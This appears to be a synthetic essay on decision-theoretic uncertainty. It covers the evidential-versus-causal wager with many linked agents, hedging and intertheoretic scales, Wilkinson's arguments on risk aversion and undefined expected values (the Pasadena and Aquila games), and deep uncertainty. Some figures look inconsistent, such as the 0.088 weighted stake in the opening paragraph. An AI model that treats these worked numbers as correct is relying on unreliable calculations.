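Suppose you are 99% confident in causal decision theory and 1% confident in evidential decision theory. If you multiply each theory's stakes by your confidence in it, you get 0.99 for causal decision theory and 0.088 for evidential decision theory, so you should take both boxes.

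Now suppose that 1,025 people elsewhere face similar choices, and that your taking one box makes each of them one percentage point more likely to take one. Each person adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the stakes for evidential decision theory, raising them to 99 lives. The stakes for causal decision theory are still one life, because you don't cause the others to do anything. Weighted by your credence in each theory, the stakes are now equal (0.01 × 99 = 0.99 × 1), and with any more linked people you should take only box B.

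The same calculation applies to the A-singleton, which loses 2.93 units of A by splitting its resources evenly. If its choice is linked to every other singleton's with a strength of 10%, and it is 99% confident in causal decision theory, it should split when there are more than about 1,414 others.

The wager is a reason to follow evidential decision theory, but that theory doesn't always recommend cooperating. If the link to B-singletons is only 3%, evidential decision theory recommends keeping everything for A. A larger population then strengthens the case for selfishness.

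The argument assumes that someone who is unsure which of two decision theories is right should hedge by weighing the stakes under each. To support this, MacAskill and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the visible box contains only a stick of gum and the other may contain a million doses. Most people would give up the gum. If the visible box instead contains a million doses, and the extra prize for taking only the other box is the gum, taking both seems right. In a study they ran with others, participants were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for evidential decision theory.

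But someone can also be uncertain about hedging. To deal with that uncertainty they need a further theory, which they can be uncertain about too, and so on forever. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and don't claim to solve it. On a rival view, people should follow the theory they find most plausible. Someone who is 99% confident in causal decision theory would then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, however many people elsewhere faced the same problem.

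### Comparing stakes across theories

Hedging also requires a common scale. When two moral theories differ about what is valuable, it is unclear how to compare a large loss on one with a large loss on the other. MacAskill and colleagues think the problem is easier here because the two decision theories can assign the same value to every outcome, such as a life saved, and differ only in which probabilities they use to calculate expected value.

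One objection is that this scale unfairly favors views on which the stakes grow with population. Suppose we assume that total and average utilitarianism agree about the stakes in a world with one person. In a world of a billion people, giving everyone one more unit of welfare would then matter a billion times as much on the total view as on the average view, so the total view would nearly always outweigh the average view. Many philosophers consider this a good reason to reject such a scale.

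The reply is that evidential decision theory doesn't always have the higher stakes. In one example, box A contains $10,000 for a good charity and box B may contain $20,000. Your evil twin, whose choice always matches yours, faces the same decision with half the money and gives to an organization that undoes the charity's work. The stakes for causal decision theory are $10,000. For evidential decision theory, they fall from $9,600 to $4,800 because the twin cancels half of what you achieve.

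This answers the analogy but only part of the worry behind it. MacAskill and colleagues themselves expect cases like the evil twin to be rare, so in practice one would usually follow evidential decision theory. One could rescale the theories to make their typical stakes equal, and someone with 99% confidence in causal decision theory would then usually follow that instead. But a life saved would then have to count for less whenever evidential decision theory recommended saving it, which is difficult to justify.

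A more serious difficulty is that the wager needs very little confidence in evidential decision theory. Even if you gave the theory a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right, about 11 trillion people with 1% links would be enough for it to decide your choice in the medicine case. Bostrom estimates that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives. Many people distrust arguments like this, known as Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous gain overrides everything else. The worry is much weaker for someone whose credence in evidential decision theory is 10% or 30%.

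In an infinite world, under the region-by-region rule, the stakes for evidential decision theory grow without limit as the region expands, while those for causal decision theory stay fixed. The result is therefore the same for any finite exchange rate between the two theories and any confidence in evidential decision theory above zero. This helps with the objection about scales, but it makes the dependence on tiny credences as extreme as possible.

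### Risk aversion across many worlds

Evidential reasoning may also limit how cautious an altruist can be. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, considers a choice between saving one person for certain and taking a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. The gamble saves about 1.027 people on average, but someone averse to risk would refuse it. If the utility of saving *x* people is √*x*, for example, the certain rescue has a utility of 1, while the gamble has an expected utility of √38 ÷ 37, or about 0.17.

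If many distant agents face similar choices and their decisions are linked to yours, choosing the gamble is evidence that they gamble too. As the number of independent gambles grows, the average number of people saved per gamble approaches 1.027, while the certain rescue always saves exactly one. With enough gambles, gambling is almost certain to save more people in total, and even a cautious altruist should prefer it. For an altruist with square-root utility, roughly 350 gambles are enough.

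Some forms of caution require many more repetitions. In one theory, an agent weights each improvement by the square of the probability of getting it, so a 50% chance of a gain counts for a quarter of the gain's value. Wilkinson suggests that 1,000 repetitions are enough for this theory too, but with these payoffs it takes about 16,500. The difference is unimportant in a world with enough linked agents, and he concludes that in moral decisions, evidential decision theory leads in practice to risk neutrality.

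The argument works only if the outcomes of the gambles are independent. A reader's comment on the forum page *Can an evidentialist be risk averse* lists unknowns that agents in different places may share, including how hard it is to align AI, how common aliens are and what consciousness requires. Repeating the gambles doesn't average out these unknowns, because if one agent is wrong about them, many others are wrong in the same way.

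Suppose each of 1,000 linked singletons can either create 10 units of happiness for certain or build a new kind of digital mind with a 50% chance of creating 25 units and a 50% chance of creating none. If success depends on local engineering, the digital minds will create close to 12,500 units in total, compared with 10,000 for the safe option, so even a risk-averse altruist should build them.

If success depends on whether minds of this kind are conscious at all, the singletons all succeed or all fail, so the total value is 25,000 or zero with equal probability. With square-root utility, building the minds has an expected utility of 0.5 × √25,000, or about 79, compared with √10,000 = 100 for the safe option. The ratio between the two doesn't depend on the number of singletons.

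We can still average out the local risks within each case, whether the minds are conscious or not. But averaging doesn't reduce the risk that comes from not knowing which of the two totals is correct. An advanced civilization may know how to control most local risks, so shared unknowns like this one could make up most of the risk that remains.

### Values in a large background

Wilkinson develops his argument assuming additive values, but says that similar results hold for average and egalitarian views. He relies on Tarsney and Thomas's finding that non-additive views often behave like additive ones when there is a large background population that our choices don't affect. Each addition barely changes the total population, so the next one is worth almost exactly as much as the last.

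This happens in the earlier example, where A-singletons care about the square root of everything spent on A anywhere. In an otherwise empty world, the first 100 units are worth 10 and the next 100 only 4.1. If others already spend 50,000 units on A, the first 100 additional units are worth 0.2235 and the next 100 0.2233. An agent could then treat every additional unit as equally valuable with almost no error.

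For an evidential decision theorist, the accuracy of the approximation depends on how much of the background is linked to the choice. Suppose there are 500 A-singletons with 100 units each, and some of them move half their resources to other things. If five do so, the value falls by 0.560, and the approximation, which treats every unit as equally valuable, gives 0.559. If all 500 do, the value falls by 65.5, but the approximation gives only 55.9.

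### When the expected value is undefined

Even if every possible outcome is finite, the expected value may not exist. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), illustrates this with the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The payoffs alternate between gains and losses and grow so quickly that their contributions to the expected value are

1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …

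In this order, the series adds up to about 0.69. If we instead take one gain and then two losses each time, the same numbers add up to about 0.35, and other orders can give any total. The outcomes have no natural order, so the game has no particular expected value.

He argues that the long-term future could be similar. In his model, life spreads into clusters that the expansion of space eventually isolates from one another. Each cluster can found new ones or die out, and he assumes that founding is at least as likely as dying. There is a 50% chance that an average year in a cluster is good and a 50% chance that it is equally bad.

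He studies this model using a simpler distribution, which he calls the Aquila game. In it, a total 100 times as large is only about ten times less likely to be exceeded. Each hundredfold step up therefore adds about ten times as much to the expected value as the step before, so the sum for good futures is infinite. The sum for bad futures is infinite and negative, so the overall expected value is undefined.

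The model has tails of this form only if clusters found new ones exactly as fast as they die. If they die faster, the expected number of cluster-years is finite, and if they reproduce faster, the total may itself be infinite, a possibility that Wilkinson sets aside. But even if clusters die faster, uncertainty about the rates can make the expected total infinite, because it is inversely proportional to the gap between them. If all small gaps are about equally plausible, a gap ten times smaller is a tenth as likely and makes the total ten times larger. Each tenfold reduction in the gap therefore adds the same amount to the sum, which never converges.

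One objection is that growth has to stop, because the affectable universe contains only about 20 billion galaxies. Wilkinson answers that we don't know for certain that it will stop, because our descendants might be able to create new universes. If the Aquila game has any probability above zero, the expected value of the whole future is undefined. Expected value theory then can't compare any two options, or even rank an option as equal to itself.

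One solution is to reject risk neutrality and let extreme outcomes count for less and less. His example uses square roots, which don't quite make the Aquila game's expected value finite, though cube roots do. He also shows that there is a risk-neutral alternative, Invariant Value Theory. It cuts off equal shares of the best and worst outcomes, such as 1% at each end, calculates the expected value of what is left, and then makes the cuts smaller and smaller. For the Aquila game, the result is always zero because the good and bad sides match. If an act adds 5 units to every outcome, the result is 5. A version that compares two options directly can handle futures that are more likely to be good than bad.

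The theory violates a standard principle called independence, on which mixing two options with the same chance of some third option shouldn't change which is better. It also implies that if the future is more likely to be good than bad, even a tiny increase in the chance that it happens, or goes well, is better than any finite benefit today. Each time the cuts become ten times smaller, the advantage of such an increase grows about tenfold, so it eventually exceeds any fixed benefit. Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory implies something similar. He leaves open whether more realistic models would produce distributions that his theory can't evaluate.

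Adding more worlds doesn't help either. The argument that repetition leads to risk neutrality depends on averages converging, and the average result of many independent Aquila games never converges.

### Deep uncertainty in a larger world

A singleton may not have precise probabilities for these calculations. Under deep uncertainty, the evidence supports only a range, with no good reason to choose one number within it. Suppose the A-singleton thinks its link to other A-singletons is 10%, but its link to B-singletons could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. With 1,001 singletons, the effect of splitting evenly ranges from a loss of 114 units of A to a gain of 204. With 1,000,001, it ranges from a loss of about 111,000 to a gain of about 207,000, so the stakes are greater but it is still unclear whether splitting evenly gains or loses value.

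Giving evidential decision theory a low weight doesn't remove the problem. At a weight of 1%, the range in the larger world still runs from a loss of about 1,100 units to a gain of about 2,100, which makes the causal loss of 2.93 negligible.

Someone who insists on precise probabilities avoids the range, but then a very small piece of evidence can change the answer. If their best estimate of the link to B-singletons moves from 4% to 4.3%, the expected effect of splitting changes from a loss of about 5,000 units to a gain of about 5,600. If we assumed that distant links don't exist just to make the calculation easy, the same rule would let us ignore any possibility whose effects are hard to estimate, including many of the ordinary causal effects of our actions on the distant future.
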